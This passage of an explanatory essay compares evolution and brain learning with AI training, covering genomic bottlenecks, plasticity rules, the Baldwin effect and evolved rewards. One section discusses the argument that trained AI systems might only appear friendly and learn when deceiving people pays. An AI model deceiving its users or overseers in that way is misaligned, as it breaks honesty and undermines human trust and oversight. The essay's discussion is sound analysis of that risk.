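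Zador and others tested the idea on artificial networks. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small "genome" network to generate the weights of a much larger one. Every neuron in the large network had a label made of ones and zeros. The small network took in the labels of two neurons and gave the strength of the connection between them. Training went in rounds:

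1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large one's weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with those the small network generates, and start again.

The table shows how well the large network recognised images using only generated weights, before any further training. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Task | Compression | Score with generated weights | Score of an ordinary trained network |
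|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated weights for the digit task reduced the score to chance, so the small network had captured specific wiring and not just the typical spread of values. In the video game BeamRider, the generated weights performed nearly as well as a trained network up to about 3,500-fold compression.

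Compression helped with new tasks only in some cases. A network learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly when it started with weights compressed from the digit task than when it started with random weights. Weights compressed from the photograph task helped a network learn to read house numbers, and worked as well as copying all the original weights, with 92 times fewer parameters. The benefit came from the early layers, which pick out simple visual features, while the last two layers slowed learning. On their original task, compressed networks started from a better position but did not learn any faster.

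The most suggestive result came from a simulated cheetah rewarded for moving forward. Ordinary networks often found odd solutions, such as tumbling on the head or sliding upside down. Networks that started from compressed weights ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50 per cent. Compressing the weights only 4.9-fold was enough to rule out the odd solutions.

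These experiments show that compact descriptions of capable networks exist, but not that natural selection would find them. Each round fed what the large network had learned straight back into its "genome", which animals cannot do. The compression was also far less than the 600,000-fold compression a human brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues note that their method should need relatively little extra information as networks grow, but they did not test it on networks anywhere near the size of a human brain.

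In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a network built from copies of one module. The network had to remember a string of ones and zeros and, for instance, tell whether the last few digits had an odd or even sum. Each time it learned to handle one length, they added another copy of the module for a longer one. They either trained the links between modules directly or had a small network generate them.

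The number of parameters grew steadily with each added module under direct training, but hardly changed when the small network generated the links. The generated links were also simpler. Two to six basic patterns were enough to reconstruct 90 per cent of their structure across 30 modules, compared with more than 25 for directly trained links. In networks with small modules, the generated links were also more robust to random damage. Some of the simplicity is built in, because the small network is a smooth function that tends to give neighbouring modules similar links. Training the small network was also more sensitive to the random starting point, and it used gradients rather than selection.

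### From compression to friendliness

Yudkowsky and Soares use the bottleneck to explain why people can be real friends, and why AI systems might only appear to be. Among our ancestors, those who looked like good friends did better. They could do this by being good friends, or by faking it and betraying people whenever that was safe. But faking it required knowing when betrayal was safe. A genome has no room for a complete guide to lying, and our ancestors had to seem honest before they were clever enough to work out for themselves when they could safely lie. Genes that made people care about their friends were a much simpler solution, so they spread.

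A model trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, including different behaviour for different situations. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should not expect even an AI trained in the social world of early humans to turn out like us. They grant that gradient descent has some preference for simple solutions, but think it is much weaker than natural selection's.

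The cheetah experiment offers some support, since a tighter bottleneck did remove the strange ways of earning reward. However, trained networks are usually much simpler than their size allows. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that engineers can often delete 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. For both neural networks and genomes, a policy of being honest is shorter to describe than one of being honest except in a long list of cases. If the exceptions earn no extra reward in training, gradient descent is unlikely to add them.

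A small genome does not clearly favour friendship either. It could build an animal that cares only about its own advantage and learns during its life when cheating helps, without inheriting any guide to lying. Lions also have to fit their instincts into a genome, and males routinely kill other males' cubs. Yudkowsky and Soares cite lions too, as a sign that human friendliness depended on particular circumstances. If most species faced the same limit without becoming friendly, the way our ancestors lived together probably explains more than the size of their genome. The more important question for AI is then whether training rewards deception, since a system that gets more reward by deceiving people in some situations has an incentive to learn which situations those are, even if honesty would be simpler.

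## What does learning early in life add?

Learning during an animal's lifetime sets much of the brain wiring that the genome is too small to specify. It also changes which genes selection favours, even though nothing the animal learns passes into its DNA. Brains learn by rules that differ from gradient descent, and none of the known rules uses information about the animal's fitness.

### Rules that work at a single connection

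Neurons send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from cell to cell at junctions called synapses. Learning changes how strongly a synapse transmits. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when cell A "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" cell B, A becomes better at firing B. *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits* quotes the passage along with its popular version, "neurons that fire together wire together". In its simplest form, Hebb's rule is:

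change in strength = learning rate × activity of sending neuron × activity of receiving neuron

Suppose a small mammal is eating red berries. One of its neurons responds to red and another to sweetness, so both are active and the synapse between them grows stronger. After enough berries, the sight of red alone helps to activate the sweetness neuron. If either neuron is silent, the product of their activities is zero and the synapse doesn't change. This learning rule is local because it uses only signals available at the synapse.

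Hebb's formula doesn't account for which neuron fired first. Experiments in the 1990s showed that the order matters, an effect called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. As *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* explains, a synapse usually strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. If neuron A fires 10 milliseconds before neuron B, and neuron C fires 10 milliseconds after B, then B's input from A grows stronger and its input from C grows weaker. After many repetitions, B responds mainly to neurons whose spikes predict its own. Markram, Gerstner and Sjöström (2012), in *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, call this a simple and elegant way to wire a brain. They also warn that most of the evidence comes from tissue in a dish, and ask whether the effect occurs in the intact brain.

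The usual limit for strengthening is a gap of about 20 milliseconds, but rewards tend to arrive seconds after the action that earned them. Dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release when an animal gets an unexpected reward, can bridge the gap. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe the process in these steps:

1. Two connected neurons are active together. This leaves a temporary chemical trace at their synapse but does not yet change its strength.
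2. The trace fades.
3. If dopamine arrives before the trace has gone, the strength changes by an amount that depends on both:

change in strength = remaining trace × dopamine signal

In theoretical models, the dopamine signal represents reward minus expected reward, so a disappointing result makes it negative and weakens the synapse.

Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who grasps at a bottle of milk and succeeds on the third try. Suppose the tries are a second apart and the milk comes a second after the last one. If a trace shrinks to 37 per cent of its size every second, then when the milk arrives, 37 per cent of the trace from the successful try remains, compared with 14 per cent from the second try and 5 per cent from the first. If traces took ten seconds to shrink that much, 90, 82 and 74 per cent would remain, and the baby would learn the failed movements almost as well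 as the successful one. Theorists therefore predicted, long before anyone had measured a trace, that traces would last about a second.

Sho Yagishita and colleagues tested the prediction in the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions. They activated both sides of a synapse ten times in one second, triggered dopamine release at various times relative to this activity, and repeated the procedure 15 times. The synapse grew if dopamine arrived during the activity or up to a second after it ended. Dopamine that came two seconds before the activity or four seconds after it had no effect. The timing differs in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. There, Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015), in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, used an order of spikes that normally weakens a synapse. The synapse grew stronger instead when dopamine followed,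 and Gerstner and colleagues report that this still happened after a delay of a minute.

### What backpropagation does differently

Backpropagation, the method that training programs use to calculate the gradient, starts with the error at the output and moves backwards through the network one layer at a time. Suppose neuron A feeds the output through a weight of 2 and neuron B through a weight of −1, and the output is too high by 0.5. Backpropagation multiplies the error by each weight, which gives 1.0 for A and −0.5 for B, so A's activity should fall and B's should rise. It then repeats the calculation for the neurons that feed A and B.

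Dopamine would deliver the same signal to both, although they need opposite corrections. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist quoted by MIT in March 2026, says this makes this kind of learning inefficient, though it works. A network can still improve because, over many attempts, the synapses that were active before good results gain strength on average.

Neuroscientists have long doubted that brains use backpropagation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists three reasons, which it takes from Whittington and Bogacz:

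- The error that each synapse would need depends on events elsewhere in the network.
- The return signal would have to pass through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, and synapses generally carry signals in only one direction.
- A neuron either fires or doesn't, so its output has no smooth slope to calculate.

Some alternatives relax these requirements. Gerstner and colleagues note that artificial networks can learn even when fixed random connections carry the error back. But according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, such methods usually perform somewhat worse or cannot train large or deep networks.

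Harnett's group has found that individual neurons do receive signals tailored to them. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) linked eight to ten neurons in each mouse's brain to a striped pattern on a screen. Half turned the pattern towards a target angle when they became more active, and the other half turned it away. The mice earned a sugary drink when the pattern reached the target, and all six improved at the task. As the pattern approached the target, signals grew relatively stronger in the dendrites (the branches that receive input) of the first group of neurons and weaker in those of the second. When the pattern moved away, the reverse happened. Activating cells that inhibit these dendrites removed the signals and disrupted learning.

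The result makes the brain look more like a network trained by backpropagation. But the signals tracked changes in the error, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also could not tell how much the signals alter synapses and how much they just help the mouse with the task at that moment.

Even these tailored signals concerned a sugary drink. No synapse receives a fitness signal, because an animal's number of surviving descendants depends on events long after the learning is over. Selection can shape only the brain's starting structure, its learning rules and the signals it treats as rewards. In a neural network, by contrast, the developers' training objective affects every weight at every step.

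### Activity before the eyes open

A kind of learning starts before an animal can see. In mammals, spontaneous waves of activity sweep across the retina while the eyes are still closed. Meister, Wong and colleagues recorded up to 100 cells at once in retinas from newborn ferrets and fetal cats (*Synchronous bursts of action potentials in ganglion cells of the developing mammalian retina*, 1991). Neighbouring cells fired together in bursts lasting a few seconds, separated by a minute or two of silence.

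Hebb's rule suggests that these waves help sort the nerve fibres from the two eyes, so the genes do not have to specify where each fibre goes. The fibres grow into a relay station deep in the brain, where they are intermingled at first and later separate into layers, each connected to one eye. Cells in the same eye often fire together and cells in different eyes rarely do, so a target neuron that already responds slightly more to the left eye will strengthen its left-eye connections and lose the others.

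Penn, Riquelme and colleagues (1998) tested this in *Competition in retinogeniculate patterning driven by spontaneous activity* by injecting one eye of young ferrets with a drug that blocks the waves. Fibres from the active eye spread into territory that normally belongs to the other eye, and the blocked eye's share shrank. Activity therefore shapes these connections before birth or eye opening. It is less certain that the firing must be synchronized. Huberman and colleagues reported in 2003 that when they disrupted the synchrony between neighbouring cells in ferrets without stopping all activity, the fibres still separated normally.

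### Critical periods and imprinting

Once the eyes open, some experience has to come at the right age. For *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure in kittens*, Hubel and Wiesel (1970) sewed one eye shut in cats of different ages and later recorded from neurons in the visual cortex. Three or four days of closure in the fourth or fifth week of life greatly reduced the number of neurons that responded to both eyes. After about three months of age, closing an eye no longer had this effect, and even more than a year of closure in an adult cat caused no detectable change. Biologists call this sensitive age range a critical period.

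Critical periods make sense if animals reliably have certain experiences early in life. Nearly every kitten that survives will use both eyes in its first weeks, so the brain can use those weeks to match the two eyes' signals and then keep the result. The drawback is that a kitten with an early eye problem may never recover normal vision.

Chicks also combine inborn preparation with learning. In filial imprinting, a newly hatched chick becomes attached to a conspicuous moving object, usually its mother, and follows it. In *Interaction between acquired preferences and developing predispositions during imprinting*, Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1985) kept chicks in the dark and then showed them either a rotating red box or a rotating stuffed jungle fowl. Two hours later, the chicks preferred whichever object they had seen. A day later, their preferences had shifted towards the fowl, even among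 chicks that had seen only the box. So chicks have an inborn bias towards things that look like a hen, and they learn which one to follow.

### A hundred million words

People compare language learning with AI training more often than any other kind of early learning. If a child hears 20,000 words a day, as Grimmer assumes, the child needs almost 14 years to hear the 100 million words that the BabyLM contest allows, and an eight-month-old has heard only about 5 million. If each token counts as a word, Olmo 3's pretraining text was about 55,000 times as long as the BabyLM limit.

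Infants can learn from very little speech. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, played babies two minutes of a synthetic voice that repeated four made-up words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order and without pauses. The only clue to where words began and ended was how often one syllable followed another. "Bi" was always followed by "da", but "ku" could be followed by any of the other three words. The babies then heard these words and three-syllable sequences that crossed a boundary between words. They listened nearly a second longer to the sequences than to the words, which suggests that they found the sequences less familiar.

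A language model also learns by picking up such regularities, but a child's experience contains more than words. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003), Mandarin speakers read to and played with nine-month-old American babies over 12 sessions. Afterwards, the babies could tell apart two Mandarin sounds about as well as babies in Taiwan. Babies who got the same material from a screen or loudspeaker learned nothing measurable. Counting words therefore understates what children have to learn from and leaves out whatever they are born with.

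### How much is innate?

Nativists hold that much of the mind's structure is inborn, while empiricists attribute most of it to general-purpose learning. Both sides have good evidence. The chicks' bias towards a hen and newborn colts' ability to walk support nativism. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) found evidence for empiricism when they rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for hearing in one half of the brain. As adults, the ferrets responded as if they saw lights that only this pathway could detect, so a region that normally handles sound had evidently learned to handle sight.

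In *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026) point out that the same cell types and patterns of connection recur across cortical areas and mammalian species, and that a few blueprints capture most of the wiring between cell types. This suggests that the cortex uses one general learning system many times. But that system has a lot of built-in structure. Neighboring neurons often remain unconnected if they belong to the wrong types, and different types seem to do different jobs.

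Some of the difference between two brains comes from chance during development, not from genes or experience. Mitchell and Cheney note that genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions still develop differently for this reason.

Nativists following the linguist Noam Chomsky argue that children hear too little to work out grammar without inborn help. Language models start with random weights and learn to write grammatically, which weakens the claim that grammar cannot be learned from examples. They are weaker evidence that children learn it this way, because the models had tens of thousands of times as many examples as children hear. Grimmer adds that standard AI training cannot settle the dispute between nativists and empiricists, because engineers assume a largely empiricist answer when they choose random starting weights and write the learning algorithm by hand. A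 fair test would let simulated evolution determine how much is built in.

### The Baldwin effect

What earlier generations learned can also affect what is inborn. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning keeps animals alive in conditions to which their genes are poorly suited, which gives selection time to favour genes that make the learned trait easier to acquire or even inborn. This process, called the Baldwin effect, does not require parents to pass on what they have learned.

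Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) demonstrated the idea in a simulation. Each individual had a network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene could be 1 (connection present), 0 (absent) or ? (undecided). Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of connections gave any benefit, which we can take to be all 1s. Having 19 of the 20 right was no better than having none right, so selection could not favor partial solutions, and evolution alone could find the answer only by chance.

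Learning changes this. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, each of 1,000 individuals got 1,000 tries at setting its undecided connections at random, and stopped if it hit on the right combination. The sooner it succeeded, the more offspring it had:

fitness = 1 + 19 × (tries left ÷ 1,000)

An individual born with the right combination had a fitness of 20, one that found it on try 100 had 18.1, and one that never found it had 1. Any gene set to 0 made success impossible. The table gives the average fitness, calculated from this formula, of individuals with no genes set to 0.

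| Genes set correctly | Genes left undecided | Combinations to try | Average fitness with learning | Fitness without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 32 | 19.4 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Without learning, the fitness landscape is flat except for a single spike. Learning adds slopes around the spike that selection can climb, because each additional correct gene makes the rest easier to find. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

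In the simulation, wrong genes disappeared within 50 generations. By then, average fitness was about 11.6, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning, according to *How to Shift Bias*. Many undecided genes remained because, as the table shows, once only five are left, learning sets them so quickly that fixing them genetically adds very little.

### Was learning necessary?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if a perfect individual appeared, mating would break up its combination of genes, so it would have fewer than one perfect child on average.

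*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that this argument was wrong. A child in this simulation gets the first part of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other, with the break at a random point. If a perfect individual mates with a random one, the child is perfect about one time in 19. Its fitness of 20 brings the perfect individual 20 matings, so the expected number of perfect children is 20 ÷ 19, slightly more than one. In large populations the number approaches two, because the perfect individual can be either parent. Without any learning, the right combination took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. With about 10,000 individuals, it was almost certain to take over eventually.

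Santos and colleagues also found that the speed of learning depended on a lucky choice of numbers. An average individual started with ten undecided genes, which have 1,024 possible settings, and had 1,000 tries. With 30 genes and the same number of tries, a learning population would need over a thousand generations.

The simulation therefore shows that learning can smooth a landscape, but not that evolution needs it to. Santos and colleagues estimate that in the original set-up, ten tries at learning were worth about as much as one extra organism, whereas Hinton and Nowlan had thought a single try could be almost as good. Learning is still worthwhile at that rate if a try takes an animal a few seconds. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, found a similar smoothing effect in a simulation in which individuals cooperated.

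There is less evidence from nature. In 2014, Santos and colleagues knew of no clear case of a trait that animals once had to learn becoming inborn in this way. Hinton and Nowlan said that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have a hard search, and that nobody knows how often that is the case.

The individuals in the simulation can also tell when they have found the right combination, a condition mentioned in a footnote. Without this ability, their learning would be useless. Real animals need a way to recognise success too, and inborn rewards such as sweetness provide it.

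### A childhood in which mistakes can kill

Hinton and Nowlan assumed that faster learners would have more offspring. Grimmer derives a similar rule from the risk of dying young. For example, each generation of a bird species might face different predators. A young bird goes through a series of attacks and has to identify the predator in each one. It escapes if it succeeds and dies with probability *ε* if it fails. Birds that survive all the attacks get one chance to breed.

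If *fₙ* is the chance of failing at attack number *n*, then:

chance of surviving childhood = (1 − *εf*₁) × (1 − *εf*₂) × (1 − *εf*₃) × …

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so:

log-fitness = sum of log(1 − *εfₙ*) over all attacks

Each term measures how well the bird does at one moment, and selection favours a high total. Suppose there are 100 attacks and each failure is fatal 5 per cent of the time. A slow learner that fails 40 times has a 13 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 60 per cent for a fast learner that fails 10 times. The fast learner is more than four times as fit, even if both would end up equally skilled.

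Engineers had already invented this objective for another reason. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) adjusts a network's starting weights so that it learns new tasks quickly, and scores those weights by how well the network performs at the end of learning. A later version, MAML++, adds up performance at every step, which made training more stable. Grimmer compares MAML's objective to a final exam and MAML++'s to regular assignments. Where mistakes during learning can kill, natural selection also depends on performance throughout learning.

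The derivation is also relevant to the dispute over what is innate. It separates two ways genes can raise the total: by giving the bird a better starting brain and by improving the way it learns. Grimmer expects that even birds with ever-changing predators would evolve an inborn ability to detect edges, and perhaps to distinguish sky, land and water, but would learn to recognise the predators themselves. More varied surroundings might favour more general ways of learning. These are predictions, since the paper proves what selection would favour in the model but does not show it happening in birds.

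The assumption of constant danger is doubtful for people. Human parents protect their children for years, so many childhood mistakes do little harm. Grimmer mentions that the model could be changed to include a safe period in infancy. This would weaken the pressure to learn quickly at that age and could leave more room for slow learning that is useful later.

Ordinary pretraining exerts no such pressure, since no bad prediction by the language model can end the run. Developers may want the model to learn faster because that would save money, but gradient descent does not adjust the starting weights to speed up learning.

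### Learning before brains

Simple learning does not require neurons. *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts into a ball when jolted. If the jolts continue at the same strength, it stops reacting, but it still contracts at a stronger jolt. This is habituation, and the response to the stronger jolt suggests that the cell is not just tired. In *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023) used a machine to deliver measured jolts and followed individual cells. Each cell switched abruptly from a high to a low chance of contracting. Earlier studies had reported a gradual decline because the cells switched at different times.

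These experiments on *Stentor* show that a single cell can adjust to its surroundings within its lifetime, which makes it plausible that some learning is much older than nervous systems. They cannot establish when learning began, because *Stentor* is a modern organism.

Through associative learning, an animal connects one event with another. If it links a smell with food, for example, it can live on food its ancestors never met. In *The evolution of associative learning*, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka (2010) proposed that this ability helped to drive the Cambrian explosion, the period beginning about 540 million years ago when most major animal groups appear in the fossil record. In their account, learning let animals move into new habitats and try new foods, and predators and prey that learned put pressure on each other. Selection then favoured genes that suited the new ways of life,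 as in the Baldwin effect.

The idea that learning contributed to the Cambrian explosion is a conjecture, and other explanations, such as a rise in oxygen, do not require learning. Learning leaves no direct fossils, so biologists have to estimate the age of associative learning from the animals that have it today. In 2023, Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported that box jellyfish, which have no central brain, can learn to avoid obstacles. The jellyfish swam in a tank with grey bars that looked like distant mangrove roots, and at first they often bumped into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes, they were colliding half as often.

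The ancestors of jellyfish and of animals with brains separated before the Cambrian, so associative learning either is older than the Cambrian explosion or evolved more than once. Ginsburg and Jablonka had allowed that it might have evolved more than once. If it is older than the explosion, learning may still have contributed to it, but does not explain the explosion's timing.

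## How do innate rewards stand in for reproduction?

An animal cannot learn from fitness, because the result comes too late and carries too little information. Suppose a small bird makes a hundred choices a day for two years and leaves three surviving young. Even if the bird could count them, it could not tell from that number which of its 73,000 choices had helped. Even an animal that learned only from births could not start learning until it had already managed to feed, hide and find a mate.

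Innate rewards such as sweetness give the bird immediate signals to learn from. These signals are proxies for reproduction. They correlated with it while selection was shaping them, but that correlation can later weaken or disappear.

### The best reward for a given learner

Which signals should the genes build? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a search problem, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, stated it formally a year later. It has five ingredients: a learner *A*, a set *R* of possible reward functions, a range of environments with a probability for each, a life history *h*, and a fitness function *F* that scores whole lives. The search runs like this:

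1. Pick a reward function *r* from *R*.
2. Draw an environment at random.
3. Let *A* live there, learning to collect as much of *r* as it can. Everything that happens to it makes up *h*.
4. Work out *F*(*h*), which plays no part in the learning.
5. Repeat over many environments and take the average.

The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

optimal reward = arg max over *r* in *R* of E[*F*(*h*)]

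The set *R* always includes a reward that copies fitness directly, for instance by giving one point per child, so the optimal reward can never do worse than the direct one. Singh and colleagues used small simulated worlds to test whether it does better.

One world was a grid of 36 squares with a box in each of two corners. A closed box held food. When the learner opened it, the box stood half-open for one step, and the learner had to eat the food in that step before it disappeared. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Every meal added one to fitness. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In one, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, and in the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

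| Situation | Food throughout: optimal | Food throughout: direct | Late food: optimal | Late food: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
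| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The "optimal" columns give the best functions the search found, and the "direct" columns give the best that respond only to eating. Both optimal functions favour opening a box, which adds no fitness in itself. When food came late, the optimal function favoured it only through a smaller penalty (−0.01 instead of −0.05), but this was enough to make the learner play with empty boxes for half its life. When food appeared, the learner already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. A learner with the direct reward had to learn this from scratch, because every situation until then had given the same reward.

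The rewards also had to be in proportion. With some reward functions, the learner kept both boxes open even longer but failed to stop and eat. In a second world, the learner needed water before it could eat, though drinking added no fitness. Every reward function that beat the direct one penalised thirst, and the best penalty was 0.04. Much larger penalties produced learners that drank too much and ate too little.

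### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

The optimal reward depends on the learner as well as the world. In a third experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square. The bird replanned its route at every step, but it planned as if what it currently saw was all there was to know, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before.

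| What the bird found rewarding | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, and actions it had not taken recently | 408.7 |

When only eating was rewarded, the bird usually got stuck. It ate the most with a reward of 0.147 for being fed and 0.989 × (1 − 1/*c*) for an action it had last taken from the same square *c* steps earlier. An action untried for ten steps therefore brought a reward of 0.89, six times as much as a meal. A bird that could remember which corridors it had just checked would have had less need for the novelty reward.

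Lifespan matters for a similar reason. A learner could manage with the direct reward if it had enough time, a stable world and a method sure to find the best behaviour eventually, but real lives are short, and mistakes made while learning reduce fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis generalise the point in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, arguing that a limited agent may serve its designer's goals better if it has different goals of its own. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached much the same view of people. They argued that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by valuing only descendants, while anyone else would do better by valuing eating and sex as well.

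Real animals seem to have such indirect rewards. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food, and the urge does not fade when no food follows. Both facts count against what psychologists once suspected, that animals learn to explore because exploring has led to food.

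In these experiments the search maximised only fitness, yet it produced learners that wanted other things, because those learners scored higher. A successful search would produce this gap between what selection favours and what an animal wants whenever the animal is a limited learner. This changes how the third premise of the motivation argument looks, because people's failure to pursue inclusive fitness as such, often presented as selection missing its target, may be a result of successful selection.

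One weakness of the experiments as a model of evolution is that the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on, then tried all or nearly all the possibilities. Later work relaxes this setup. Barto (2010) reports finding good rewards for the box world by starting from a random one and climbing the fitness gradient. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation with births and deaths in which abundant food stopped rewards from evolving, presumably because agents survived regardless of what they found rewarding. Rewards for less important foods were also less stable than those for ordinary food. Selection seems to keep a reward stable only to the extent that survival depends on it.

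### Evolved goals in an artificial world

David Ackley and Michael Littman had combined evolved rewards with learning as early as 1991. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks:

- The evaluation network judged how good the agent's present situation was. Its weights came from the agent's parents and never changed during life.
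- The action network chose where to move. It started with inherited weights and then learned.

After each move, the agent compared its evaluation of the new situation with that of the old one. An improvement made the move more likely in future, and a decline made it less likely. Agents that found enough food reproduced, with mutations, so goals that led to useful learning spread without anyone writing a fitness function.

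Ackley and Littman measured how long populations lasted before dying out. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, those with learning alone lasted nearly as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. Ackley and Littman gave no error margins or statistical tests, and too few details for others to repeat the work exactly. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt their simulated world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, stopping every run at 2,000 steps.

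| Population | Mean survival (steps) | Runs still going at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Neither (fixed random weights) | 905 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The top two places match the original. But agents that both learned and evolved survived only about 60 steps longer than agents that only learned, and agents that only evolved did worse than those that did neither. The run was short enough that few generations could pass, which may explain why selection achieved little, but not why it did harm. The design of the learner mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, agents that only learned survived for 1,149 steps, longer than networks with both learning and evolution.

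Early in the original runs, some of which lasted millions of steps, genes that made the evaluation network favour food varied little between agents, because the agents needed that judgement to learn to approach plants. Later, approaching plants became inborn, as in the Baldwin effect. The genes for valuing food then began to vary, since an agent that approached plants anyway could survive even if its evaluation network rated them poorly. Ackley and Littman called this protection of bad goals by good habits "shielding". The 2026 runs were too short to test it. If shielding happens in nature, some innate rewards may be poor guides even to what helped an animal's ancestors, because selection had stopped maintaining them.

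### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes proposes that the human brain has a similar division, into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he suggests that the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and learns from scratch. This means that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through experience, although genes set its architecture and learning rules. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and sends the rewards that direct the learning.

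On this account, a squirrel and a person have broadly similar learning machinery. They grow up to do different things partly because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards, say, the respect of other people. Byrnes admits this example is oversimplified.

The steering subsystem can also act by itself when there is no time to learn. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, which usually means a diving bird. The circuit that makes it run takes its visual input from the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, even though the mouse also has a visual cortex. Byrnes thinks this second visual system is necessary, though some writers regard it as clumsy design. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise diving birds, but which of its neurons do so depends on what the mouse has seen, so genes cannot wire those neurons to the legs in advance.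 Fruit flies have a similar arrangement for smell, with one pathway that learns and another that is innate.

*The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, praises this account as a remarkable synthesis. The account is still a hypothesis, and its figure of 90 per cent is especially uncertain. Comparisons between species loosely fit the account. The telencephalon, which overlaps heavily with the learning subsystem, makes up 87 per cent of the human brain, 79 per cent of a chimpanzee's, 51 per cent of a chicken's and 22 per cent of a frog's. But that pattern would also appear if the extra tissue came with a lot of innate knowledge.

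Byrnes distinguishes the rewards a mind needs to become intelligent from those it doesn't. He considers curiosity necessary, at least early in life, much as the worm-hunting bird needed novelty. He thinks a mind can become intelligent without social instincts such as guilt, loyalty and sympathy, because people with very unusual social feelings can still be highly intelligent. If he is right, selecting only for intelligence need not produce kindness.

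### Can genes refer to what a brain has learned?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, drew a wider conclusion from the problem of the mouse's visual cortex in July 2022:

1. People learn abstract concepts, such as death, from experience.
2. Which neurons come to represent a concept depends on that experience.
3. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear.
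4. They can connect circuits to the senses, because the nerve cells that leave the eye end up in predictable places.
5. So people's attitudes to abstract things must come from fairly simple innate circuits combined with learning.

The concept of a person, for example, may not form in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner points to people born blind, whose brains organise themselves quite differently. A circuit wired to the concept's usual location would miss it in them, yet they care about other people as much as anyone does.

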